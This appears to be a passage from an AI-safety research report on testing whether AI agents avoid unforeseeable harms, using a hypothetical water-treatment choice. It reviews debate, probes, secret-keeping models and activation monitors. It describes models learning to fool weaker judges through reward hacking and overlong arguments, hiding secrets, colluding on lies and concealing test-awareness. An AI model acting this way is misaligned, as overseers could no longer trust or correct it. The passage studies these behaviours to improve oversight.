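They could also train both copies on the reviewers' labels for other inhibitors before the purchase. Some of these labels would approve cheap products that the hazard copy believes to be dangerous. If the hazard copy avoids B without this training but buys it afterward, then training on approval has removed the aversion, which is what developers most need to know about.

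Slocum and colleagues measured whether models believe and use implanted facts, but not whether the models avoid harms that follow from them. Testing this on 50 hazards with their method would require separate documents and a separate training run for each hazard. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, describe a method that needs only one training run. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, always stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that it would learn to treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge.

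On simple questions, the original model acted on an unfamiliar fact from the prompt without citing the prompt in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs instilled in separate training runs. It was also more likely to attribute invented recent events to the prompt, apparently because it had no earlier knowledge of them, and it might do the same with a newly invented reaction. In a preliminary test, Sutradhar and Roger found no benefit from using the method in alignment audits. The small models they studied often acted as if they believed ordinary prompts anyway.

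### Harms that people already condemn

In all of these experiments, someone knows the hidden answer. Toxicologists know that inhibitor C is harmful, and an agent's modern training text probably includes both their findings and the opinion that nobody should drink it. If the agent rejects C against the reviewers' advice, it may only be repeating the judgement of better-informed people.

Burns and colleagues call this problem pretraining leakage. Their student models had already been trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, so they could easily overcome a few bad labels from a small model. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. Clymer and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tests by imitating human judgement. Because the experiments share this weakness, passing several of them is weaker evidence than passing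 the same number of independent tests.

Using a small model as the overseer may also make the task easier. GPT-4 probably hadn't learned in pretraining what mistakes a much weaker model makes, so it had to learn them from the labels. A future model will have learned from its training text how people reason and where they tend to make mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that models could be more prone to copying the overseer when the overseer is human.

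Using invented hazards removes part of the leak from training text. No text describes the reaction between B and the alloy, so the agent cannot have read a warning about it. But it has read that kidney damage is bad and that people blame those who cause it. The asbestos test, using a model trained on text up to 1913, would remove more of the leak because most of the later outrage would also be missing from the training text.

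Clymer and colleagues suggest studying tasks at which language models already beat people, such as predicting the next word of a text. Experimenters can grade those predictions without being able to make them, because the text contains the answer. If nobody ever discovers a harm, experimenters have no such answer to grade against. They could invent a kind of injury that no one has written about, but to grade the agent's choice they would still have to decide for themselves that the injury counts as harm.

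## Debate experiments: helping a weaker judge check a stronger model

When nobody can grade a forecast, an overseer might still be able to follow an argument about it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either. The models take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, then decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

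The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false conclusion needs at least one false step to support it, and the opponent only has to find that step. Suppose the question is how a simulation of about a million steps ends, and the judge can check only one step. One debater states the result at the end and at the halfway point, and the opponent picks the half it says is wrong. After 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step, and the judge can settle the question by checking it.

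Irving and colleagues tried a small version with handwritten digits. The judge, a network that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time.

### A debate about inhibitor B

Suppose the city has two copies of the agent argue before its panel, a defender for B and a critic against it. If the critic only announced a 20% risk, the panel would have little reason to raise its own estimate of 1%. The critic has to break the forecast into steps the panel can check, such as these invented ones.

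| Step | Critic's estimate | What the panel could check |
|---|---|---|
| Certain bacteria colonise the pipes | 50% | Swabs from pipes that the city has dug up |
| If so, they turn B into a toxic compound | 80% | A laboratory culture with B and a piece of the alloy |
| If so, the compound reaches a harmful level at the tap | 50% | Flow measurements and a dilution calculation |

Multiplying the three estimates gives 20%. The defender attacks whichever step looks weakest. It might argue that water moves too fast for the compound to build up, so the last estimate should be 5%. The total would then be 2%, below the 3% at which A becomes the better choice. The panel now has to settle only the question of dilution, which the debaters can divide into smaller questions until they reach something the city can measure. If the critic had made up the reaction, the defender could ask for the culture and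 win when no toxic compound appeared.

If the critic succeeds, people who have heard the debate can predict the harm before the city chooses, so it is no longer unforeseeable. But the method needs steps that people can check, and Irving and colleagues point out that halving a simulation fails if the simulation includes random events. A dishonest debater can then choose events that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination. Ten years of water flowing through a city's pipes involve many random events, and they left open how to debate such cases.

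### Experiments with AI and human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve programming problems and logic puzzles. The same model also acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

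| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

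In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the mistake that matters most in the water case, where the panel wrongly approves B.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition was met in the two pairings where debate didn't help. In the correct verdicts they reviewed from gpt-oss-20B, the model had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this. Where debate helped, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's, so a judge is unlikely to catch a harm that the critic misses. Letting the debaters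 reply to each other changed at most 6% of the verdicts in these pairings.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both people and models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technologies such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, and judges chose which statement they thought was true before and after reading the debate. Across five experiments, 507 people took part.

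| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Accuracy among people who heard a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. They had started ahead of the debate group, so the two groups finished only 9 points apart, and the debate group's 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was generally informative. After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about 28% of the sample. For this reason, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recommends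 asking judges for probabilities, which should make a debate that nobody can decide end in low confidence instead of a confident mistake.

The two studies may disagree because their judges stood to gain different things. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, while most of their human judges had not read them. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole problem, but some had a critic better at finding mistakes than they were. These judges could also test an objection to a program by working through an example, whereas a judge can't test a claim about mirror life from a debate transcript alone.

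The critic in the programming and logic tasks could also agree with a correct solution, while one debater in the other study always had to defend a falsehood as well as it could. That requirement may have misled judges who were right at the start. Like the judges in that study, the panel in the water case lacks the facts, but it could test some of the critic's claims if the city paid for the laboratory work.

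### Larger gaps in ability

A future agent may be much further ahead of its judges than the debaters in these experiments were. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on this gap using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* in a game and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

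1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

They had models play four games and rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to a rating of general ability, based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. From these lines, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher in general ability, allowing for intermediate models that each check the next.

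| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Detecting sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a war game | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the other games' rates but hardly better than no oversight, since a judge who flips a coin succeeds half the time. As the capability gap grows, success falls further in the other games and settles near 50% in debate. More encouragingly, on questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but did not win more often as debaters. This pattern may not hold if the debaters collude against the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out.

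Those debaters had not been trained to win, either. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker judge accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. An even weaker judge was fooled sooner, but adding a rebuttal made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even though they hardly changed judges' verdicts in the programming and logic tasks.

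The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its word count. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they kept the critic from explaining itself fully, and a true warning about pipe chemistry could easily need more.

Weak judges might do better when the models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger groups of judges. Cooperation also carries a risk. If two copies of the agent both had a reason to keep quiet about B, they could quickly agree that it was safe. Irving and colleagues kept debate competitive because models rewarded for agreeing might settle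 on the same lie.

### Forecasts with no short argument

The agent may have reached its 20% forecast by combining 1,000 weak patterns in records of pipes, water and bacteria, rather than by anything like the critic's three steps. If the patterns are independent and equally strong, each needs to multiply the odds of harm by only about 1.003 for them together to raise the risk from 1% to 20%. A panel that checked ten of them and found all ten correct would raise its estimate from 1% to only about 1.03%, so the critic would lose even if the forecast were right.

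Irving and colleagues suggested that a debater summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of it. They think this works if the pieces of evidence can be added together, but are not sure it works otherwise. Many of the 1,000 patterns might be different signs that the pipes are old. Adding them up would then count the same evidence many times, and the panel could not tell this by looking at any one pattern.

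More generally, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short enough for an AI to judge while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out. A dishonest debater can also hide a false claim in a long argument. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor, so the honest one cannot say which range contains one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A defender of B could likewise divide "B is safe" into thousands of claims, one of them false, and challenge the critic to find it.

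*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in its opponent's argument.

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

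If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover cannot reliably show that any of these numbers is wrong, so it gains little from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, win against false arguments with effort comparable to the prover's. (They corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026.)

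A true argument is sure to win only if it is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. If two-thirds of studies say a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000.

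By this measure, the 1,000 independent patterns form a good argument. About 350 of them are enough to raise the risk from 1% to 3%, so the case against B holds even if the other 650 contribute nothing, and ρ is only about 1.5. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims it considers at once, so the prover would have to arrange the patterns in small groups, and the argument would have to be stable within each group. A person must also judge whichever pattern the debate ends on. To confirm that one pattern multiplies the odds of harm by 1.003, the panel would need records of the harm from an enormous number of cities, and those records don't exist because nobody suspected the harm.

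The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when their conclusions are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, but it is safe only if the prover has to show that B is safe, because rejecting its argument then keeps B out of the pipes. If the prover has to show that B is dangerous, rejecting its argument lets B in. Developers could always require proof of safety, but they would then turn down many harmless chemicals.

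In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned than from computing power. In their model, the debaters must learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. In one example, opposed debaters can keep giving the wrong answer half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

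A judge's mistakes do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. If cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, then *k* wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to *k* × *d*. With unforeseeable harms, the panel would tend to make the same mistake every time rather than only occasionally.

Lechner and colleagues still assume that every question has a winning line of argument, one that leads the judge to the right answer whatever the opponent replies. There may be no such argument for a forecast based on patterns that no person can assess. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* concludes that an overseer would need to learn or access everything the model knows, because otherwise a harmful plan could look good.

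### A verdict against B

If the critic wins and the panel decides that B is dangerous, the critic's claim has survived an attack by an equally knowledgeable opponent. That is evidence that the forecast is right, but its strength depends on how accurate such verdicts are. Suppose a hazardous inhibitor has a 20% risk of serious harm instead of the usual 1%. The overall risk from B then passes 3% only when the panel thinks B is more than 10.5% likely to be hazardous. If the panel initially puts this probability at 1%, the verdict has to multiply the odds by about 12, so a panel that is equally accurate on both kinds of inhibitor would have to be right about 92% of the time. People in the mirror-life debates were right 57.6% of the time. At that accuracy, a verdict of "dangerous" is only 1.4 times as likely for a hazardous inhibitor as for an ordinary one, and it raises the probability from 1%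 to about 1.4%. A positive laboratory culture could raise it much more, and later events could eventually settle whether the forecast was good.

The verdict is weak evidence about whether the agent is averse to harm. The critic earns its reward by winning, so a critic that was indifferent to the residents would describe the hazard in the same words. It might argue equally well for B if the developers told it to.

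Developers could watch what the agent orders when no debate follows. Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly for training, after which the agent can give its answer without one. An agent trained this way might choose A to avoid the harm it foresees, or because it has learned that a critic would defeat B. In the second case, it still follows a policy of avoiding disapproval, although the panel judging it is better informed. If the harm can be predicted only from 1,000 weak patterns that no critic could explain to the panel, such an agent would expect B to win a debate and would order B.

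## Evidence from inside the model

An agent that forecasts harm from 1,000 weak patterns may be unable to explain the forecast, but it must compute the forecast somewhere to use it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The list for one layer at one point in the text is a hidden state. If the 20% estimate for inhibitor B leaves a trace in these numbers, a tester could look for it without questioning the agent.

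The usual tool is a probe, which takes a hidden state *h* and returns a probability. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b* to get a score, *w*·*h* + *b*, and converts the score to a probability. To build a probe for harm, testers could collect 2,000 old decisions about chemicals whose effects are now known and record the agent's hidden state as it reads each one. They would choose the weights that best separate the harmful chemicals from the harmless ones, then apply the same weights while the agent reads about B.

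### What a harm probe might detect

People know the effects of all 2,000 chemicals, so "this will cause harm" and "people would call this harmful" have the same label in every training case. A probe that detects either one fits the data perfectly. The probe now serves as the reporter, and the testers again can't tell whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator.

The result may depend on which of the two the agent represents more strongly. Suppose the hidden state contains one feature for predicted harm, *t*, and another for expected human judgement, *j*. Each is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and their strengths are *a* and *s*. A common way to set the weights is to subtract the average hidden state of the harmless cases from that of the harmful ones. The probe's score is then proportional to

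*a*²*t* + *s*²*j*.

If expected judgement is twice as strong as predicted harm (*a* = 1, *s* = 2), every training case scores +5 or −5, and the probe classifies them all correctly. In B, the agent predicts harm but expects people to see none, so the score is 1 − 4 = −3 and the probe classifies B as safe. A language model learns mainly by predicting what people write, so it may well represent their opinions strongly.

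Such features can overlap in a real monitor. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes for reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it scores well through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a signal using simple synthetic examples of code, and probes for it caught cases in agents' work that a monitor reading the written reasoning missed. The signal accompanies concepts such as cheating and gaming a metric, but also avoiding detection. This mixture hardly matters for catching cheating, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to tell harm aversion from disapproval avoidance.

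Testers could use cases where people were wrong to tell whether a probe detects predicted harm or human judgement. The cases should include both harms that people missed and false alarms about harmless things, because a probe that flags everything would catch all the missed harms. A probe for predicted harm should flag only the missed harms, and a probe for human judgement should flag only the false alarms. Testers could also add some of these cases to the training data, so that predicted harm and human judgement no longer match in every example.

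It is difficult to choose whose mistakes to test the probe on. If the public was wrong about a chemical but toxicologists were right, a probe could pass by detecting what a toxicologist would say. Invented hazards, which experimenters implant by training the agent on made-up documents, rule that out for the hazard itself. Another option is chess, where computers have worked out the exact result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, including some that even grandmasters misjudge. Testers could train a probe for "White can win" on positions that grandmasters judge correctly, then try it on those they get wrong. If the probe still gave the right answers, it would be detecting something other than human opinion, but the result would be about chess rather than harm.

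### Quirky models

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, built models that have learned the right answer but give a wrong one on cue. They trained each model to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Bob represents the mistaken overseer. Mallen and Belrose then trained probes on prompts without Bob's name, which the model answered truthfully, and applied them to prompts that included his name.

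A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In an expanded version with 12 datasets, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. It recovered 75% when the questions were also harder than any in its training data. The models evidently still represented the truth, especially in their middle layers, while they wrote Bob's errors.

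This result is encouraging because testers would also have to train a harm probe on easy cases and apply it to hard ones. But the models had learned the truth before a short period of extra training taught them to misreport it for Bob. An agent that had learned from the start to reason as its reviewers do might keep no separate record of the truth. Also, people could answer all the questions, so the probes may have found what a careful person would say.

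Other probes have carried over less well to new kinds of question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found signals of truthfulness inside models, but these generalized only between tasks that called for similar skills. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction by averaging the difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers, using 50 questions at a time. The direction from school science questions also picked out right answers in related subjects, where it beat the model's own scoring by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They offer a geometric explanation, which is that the directions for different kinds of question were almost at right angles in two of the three models they compared.

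A probe trained on familiar poisons could fail on B for the same reason. A low score could mean either that the agent predicts no harm or that it represents this harm in a direction the probe doesn't cover.

### Models trained to keep a secret

An agent could also conceal what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

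| Secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word but never writes it |
| An instruction in an encoded part of the prompt | Follows the instruction but never reveals it |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that fits the gender but denies knowing it |

A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. In some trials it saw only a prompt and the reply, and in others it also got a readout of the secret-keeper's hidden states. One readout, the logit lens, lists the most likely next words if the model's output were computed directly from a middle layer. Another uses a sparse autoencoder to break a hidden state into features that are each rarely active and that people or models can describe in words.

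When the auditor asked ordinary questions, these readouts significantly improved its guesses in most settings. The same readouts from the model before its secret training generally did not help, so the improvement came from the secret knowledge. The encoded instruction was a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some of it. The readouts were less useful when the auditor asked about the secret directly, because the secret-keeper could refuse without retrieving the secret, and its hidden states often contained no trace of it. Testers should therefore read the water agent's activations while it is choosing an inhibitor, when the forecast would have to be active to affect the choice.

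Cywiński and colleagues got their best results without looking inside the model. They wrote the first words of its reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it finish the sentence. With this method and a related one, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English. In the water case, testers could start the agent's report with "The danger that the panel has missed is", but an agent with no warning to give would also have to finish the sentence, and the testers could not check what it wrote.

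An earlier version of the experiment made internal tools look more effective than they were. Cywiński and colleagues had trained two kinds of secret-keeping model on only the secret and the denials, which biased the models' activations towards the secret all the time. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. Experimenters who teach an agent about an invented hazard and then use a probe to look for that knowledge would need a similar precaution. Otherwise, the probe could succeed because of how they trained the agent.

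### How much hidden states add to stated answers

Most models have not been trained to keep secrets, so their hidden states may hold little that their answers leave out. In October 2026, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* reported 36 comparisons across 12 models. The hidden states mostly held no more information than the answers, with TruthfulQA as the exception.

Two other recent studies also found small gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted a model's mistakes from everything its output revealed, then measured how much the hidden states added. It used multiple-choice questions and a task in which the model had to correctly give real identifiers from a database. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based on features of the prompt alone, such as how obscure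 the subject of the question was. Armstrong and colleagues used a weaker comparison, the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer.

| Study | What the hidden states had to beat | Gain from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Probability of each answer | 38.1 to 51.8 percentage points |
| Armstrong and colleagues, factual questions | Probability of each answer | Up to 32.0 percentage points |
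| *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, multiple choice | Combined information from the output | 0.0289 and 0.0596 AUROC |
| *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, identifiers | Combined information from the output | 0.0016 and 0.0040 AUROC |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Features of the prompt | −2.5 to 3.0 percentage points |

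The gains shrink as the comparison gets stronger. A large gain over a weak comparison may only show that the model turned its knowledge into answers poorly, which better questioning could fix. On the identifier task, the output already predicted mistakes almost perfectly, leaving little room for improvement.

The TruthfulQA exception looks promising because many people get its questions wrong. In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, choosing answers by the models' probabilities was right only 28.7–39.5% of the time, while the hidden-state method was right 72.1–81.2% of the time. However, people wrote the right answers, so a probe could pass by detecting what well-informed people say. It could also pass by detecting caution. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a forum post, points out that for the question "Are you conscious?", the dataset marks "I am an AI and I don't know the answer"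 as true. A probe trained on such labels may learn to rate careful-sounding answers as true, and a careful-sounding assessment could still describe B as safe.

Hidden states may be most useful for numbers that people seldom write about. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), simple linear models read economic statistics from language models' hidden states after training on a few dozen known values. They often beat the language models' stated estimates, especially for less common statistics. By learning from other statistics, they could even beat those estimates for a statistic with no known values in the training data. The risk from B is also an obscure number, so this result is the best reason to expect a probe to improve on the agent's stated estimate. However, the economic estimates could be checked against published figures, and there is no published figure for the true risk from B.

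*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests why a model's hidden states might reveal so little about its mistakes. A model that refuses to answer must compute that decision, so the hidden state must contain it. But whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether it is correct. Similarly, a probe could find the agent's forecast that B is dangerous only if the agent has made one. If the agent knows the separate facts about the alloys, the water chemistry and the bacteria but has never put them together, there is no forecast for the probe to find.

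The small gains make it less likely that ordinary models contain many forecasts that better tools would uncover. They don't rule out that a model foresees a few serious harms without reporting them, because AUROC averages over all the cases. Suppose a test includes 1,000 harmful chemicals, and the agent's answers rank ten of them below every harmless one. If a ranking based on its hidden states puts those ten above every harmless one and leaves the rest in the same order, AUROC rises by only 0.01. Testers looking for unforeseeable harms would have to report those ten separately, as they would the mistakes that a student model copies from its overseer.

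The models in these comparisons also had no particular reason to hide anything. An agent that had learned to tell reviewers what the reviewers already believe might report much less than it knew. The secret-keeping experiments resemble that case more closely.

### Predicting how a value will carry over

Reading a forecast about B would show testers what the agent predicts, but they also want to know how it will handle harms that no test can include. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026) used hidden states to predict how training a model to follow one value would change its behaviour on other values.

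They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. To find out what training does, they trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of the values, one at a time, by two methods. They then gave each copy dilemmas in which two values called for different actions, and had another language model score its choices. If a copy acts on a value with frequency *a* before training and *a*′ after, the effect is

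(*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if the frequency rises, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if it falls.

For example, if honesty training raises the rate at which a model avoids harm from 60% to 70%, the effect is 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from the untrained models. For each value, they ran the model on answers that followed the value and answers that went against it. One of their methods took the average difference in activations between the two sets. If the differences for two values pointed in similar directions, they predicted that training on one would strengthen the other. The best methods that used activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. No method of this kind could have exceeded about 0.89, because it predicts the same effect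 in both directions, and training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, but developers could use such predictions to decide what to test first. The result also shows that the internal representation of a value in use is a much better guide than its description. Two developers could both write "avoid harm" in a constitution and get different behaviour if their models associate different things with the phrase.

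For unforeseeable harms, the method has the same limitation as a probe. The examples that define a value are answers that people or models can identify as following it, and in these examples, avoiding harm usually also avoids disapproval. Liu and colleagues could check their predictions because another model could identify which value each choice supported. But a scorer who knew only what the reviewers know would record choosing B as harmless.

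### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its builder chose to look for, so nobody will build one for the reaction between B and the bacteria unless they have already thought of that reaction. Researchers have therefore started to build tools that describe a hidden state in words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a preliminary tool in *Circuits Updates* that lists concepts represented in a model's middle layers. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, so it might help reveal a forecast that the agent reaches in several steps.

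*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing whole descriptions of a model's hidden states. One copy of the model under study turns a hidden state into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the hidden state. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

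This closely resembles the ELK competition's proposal to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI, and has the same weakness, because the two copies could develop a code. Even without a code, a false detail may remain in the text if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. They checked their case studies by independent methods. Testers could check a description of B's chemistry in the laboratory only if it named a specific reaction.

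In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models write down less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly.

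An investigator would recognize misbehaviour once a monitor reported it, but a report of unforeseeable harm would sound wrong to every expert who read it, so the experts would have trouble telling a discovery from a mistranslation. If one inhibitor in 100 is hazardous, even a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of the hazardous inhibitors and 90% of the safe ones gives 11 false warnings for every true one.

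### Whether the representation drives the choice

Suppose a reliable tool shows that the agent predicts a 20% risk from B. This would answer the first of the three questions about the agent, whether it foresees the harm. It would not show whether the forecast changes the agent's choice, because information can be present in a model's hidden states without affecting what the model does. On TruthfulQA, the models' hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones far better than their answer probabilities did. Similarly, an agent could represent the danger of B and still buy it because it is cheaper.

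Testers can change the agent's internal representation of the harm and see whether its choice changes. They leave the prompt alone and, as the agent works, add a multiple of the probe's weights to its hidden state to raise the harm reading, or subtract one to lower it. Testers could also change a fact about the pipes in the prompt, but that doesn't work well if the forecast comes from 1,000 weak patterns, since no single fact matters much. Changing the hidden state changes the forecast directly, so testers don't need to know which patterns produced it.

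The size of the change matters too. At the original prices, an agent that weighs harm properly should switch from A to B when its estimate for B falls below 3%. If B were $5 million cheaper instead of $2 million, it should switch below 6%. If the switching point moves with the price in this way, the reading probably works as an estimate of risk. As a control, the testers should make equally large changes in random directions, because any large enough disturbance could change the agent's decision.

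A probe may detect a fact accurately without giving testers a way to change what the model says about it. *The kinematics of factual commitment in Llama 3.1 8B*, a forum post, describes adding a vector extracted from TruthfulQA back into the model as it wrote. The answers became more hedged, but the facts in them stayed the same. This is a single informal experiment, but it shows why a high probe score is poor evidence that a direction drives behaviour. If testers lowered the water agent's harm reading and it wrote a more relaxed report but still ordered A, they would have changed its tone without learning why it ordered A.

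Interventions could also help answer the third question, whether the agent avoids the harm itself or only the blame for it. The testers would need a second probe for expected blame, so that they could change one reading while holding the other at its original value. If they lowered the harm reading without holding the blame reading fixed, the agent would also expect less blame, and could switch to B for either reason.

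| Change to an agent that chose A | Agent that avoids harm | Agent that avoids blame |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the harm reading, hold expected blame fixed | Switches to B | Stays with A |
| Lower expected blame, hold the harm reading fixed | Stays with A | Switches to B |

This test would not need a label for B, because its result doesn't depend on whether the 20% forecast is right, but it would need two directions whose readings testers can change separately. If the directions overlap with a cosine of 0.9, a push that lowers the harm reading by ten units also lowers the blame reading by nine. The testers could remove the shared part, but less than half of each direction's length would be left, and what remained might no longer represent harm or blame in the agent. Training the probes on cases where harm and blame differ would help separate them, but people can supply such cases only for harms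 that somebody has recognized.

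## How current agents treat harms that people can recognise

People can grade an agent's conduct only on harms that somebody has recognised, but these tests are still relevant to inhibitor B. If an agent takes an action that it correctly predicts will hurt someone, developers have little reason to expect it to reject B because of a forecast that only it can make. The tests have to distinguish agents that fail to predict a harm from agents that predict it and act anyway. Several recent studies do this by giving a model the same situation twice, once as a question and once as a task to carry out.

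### Harms that no single screen shows

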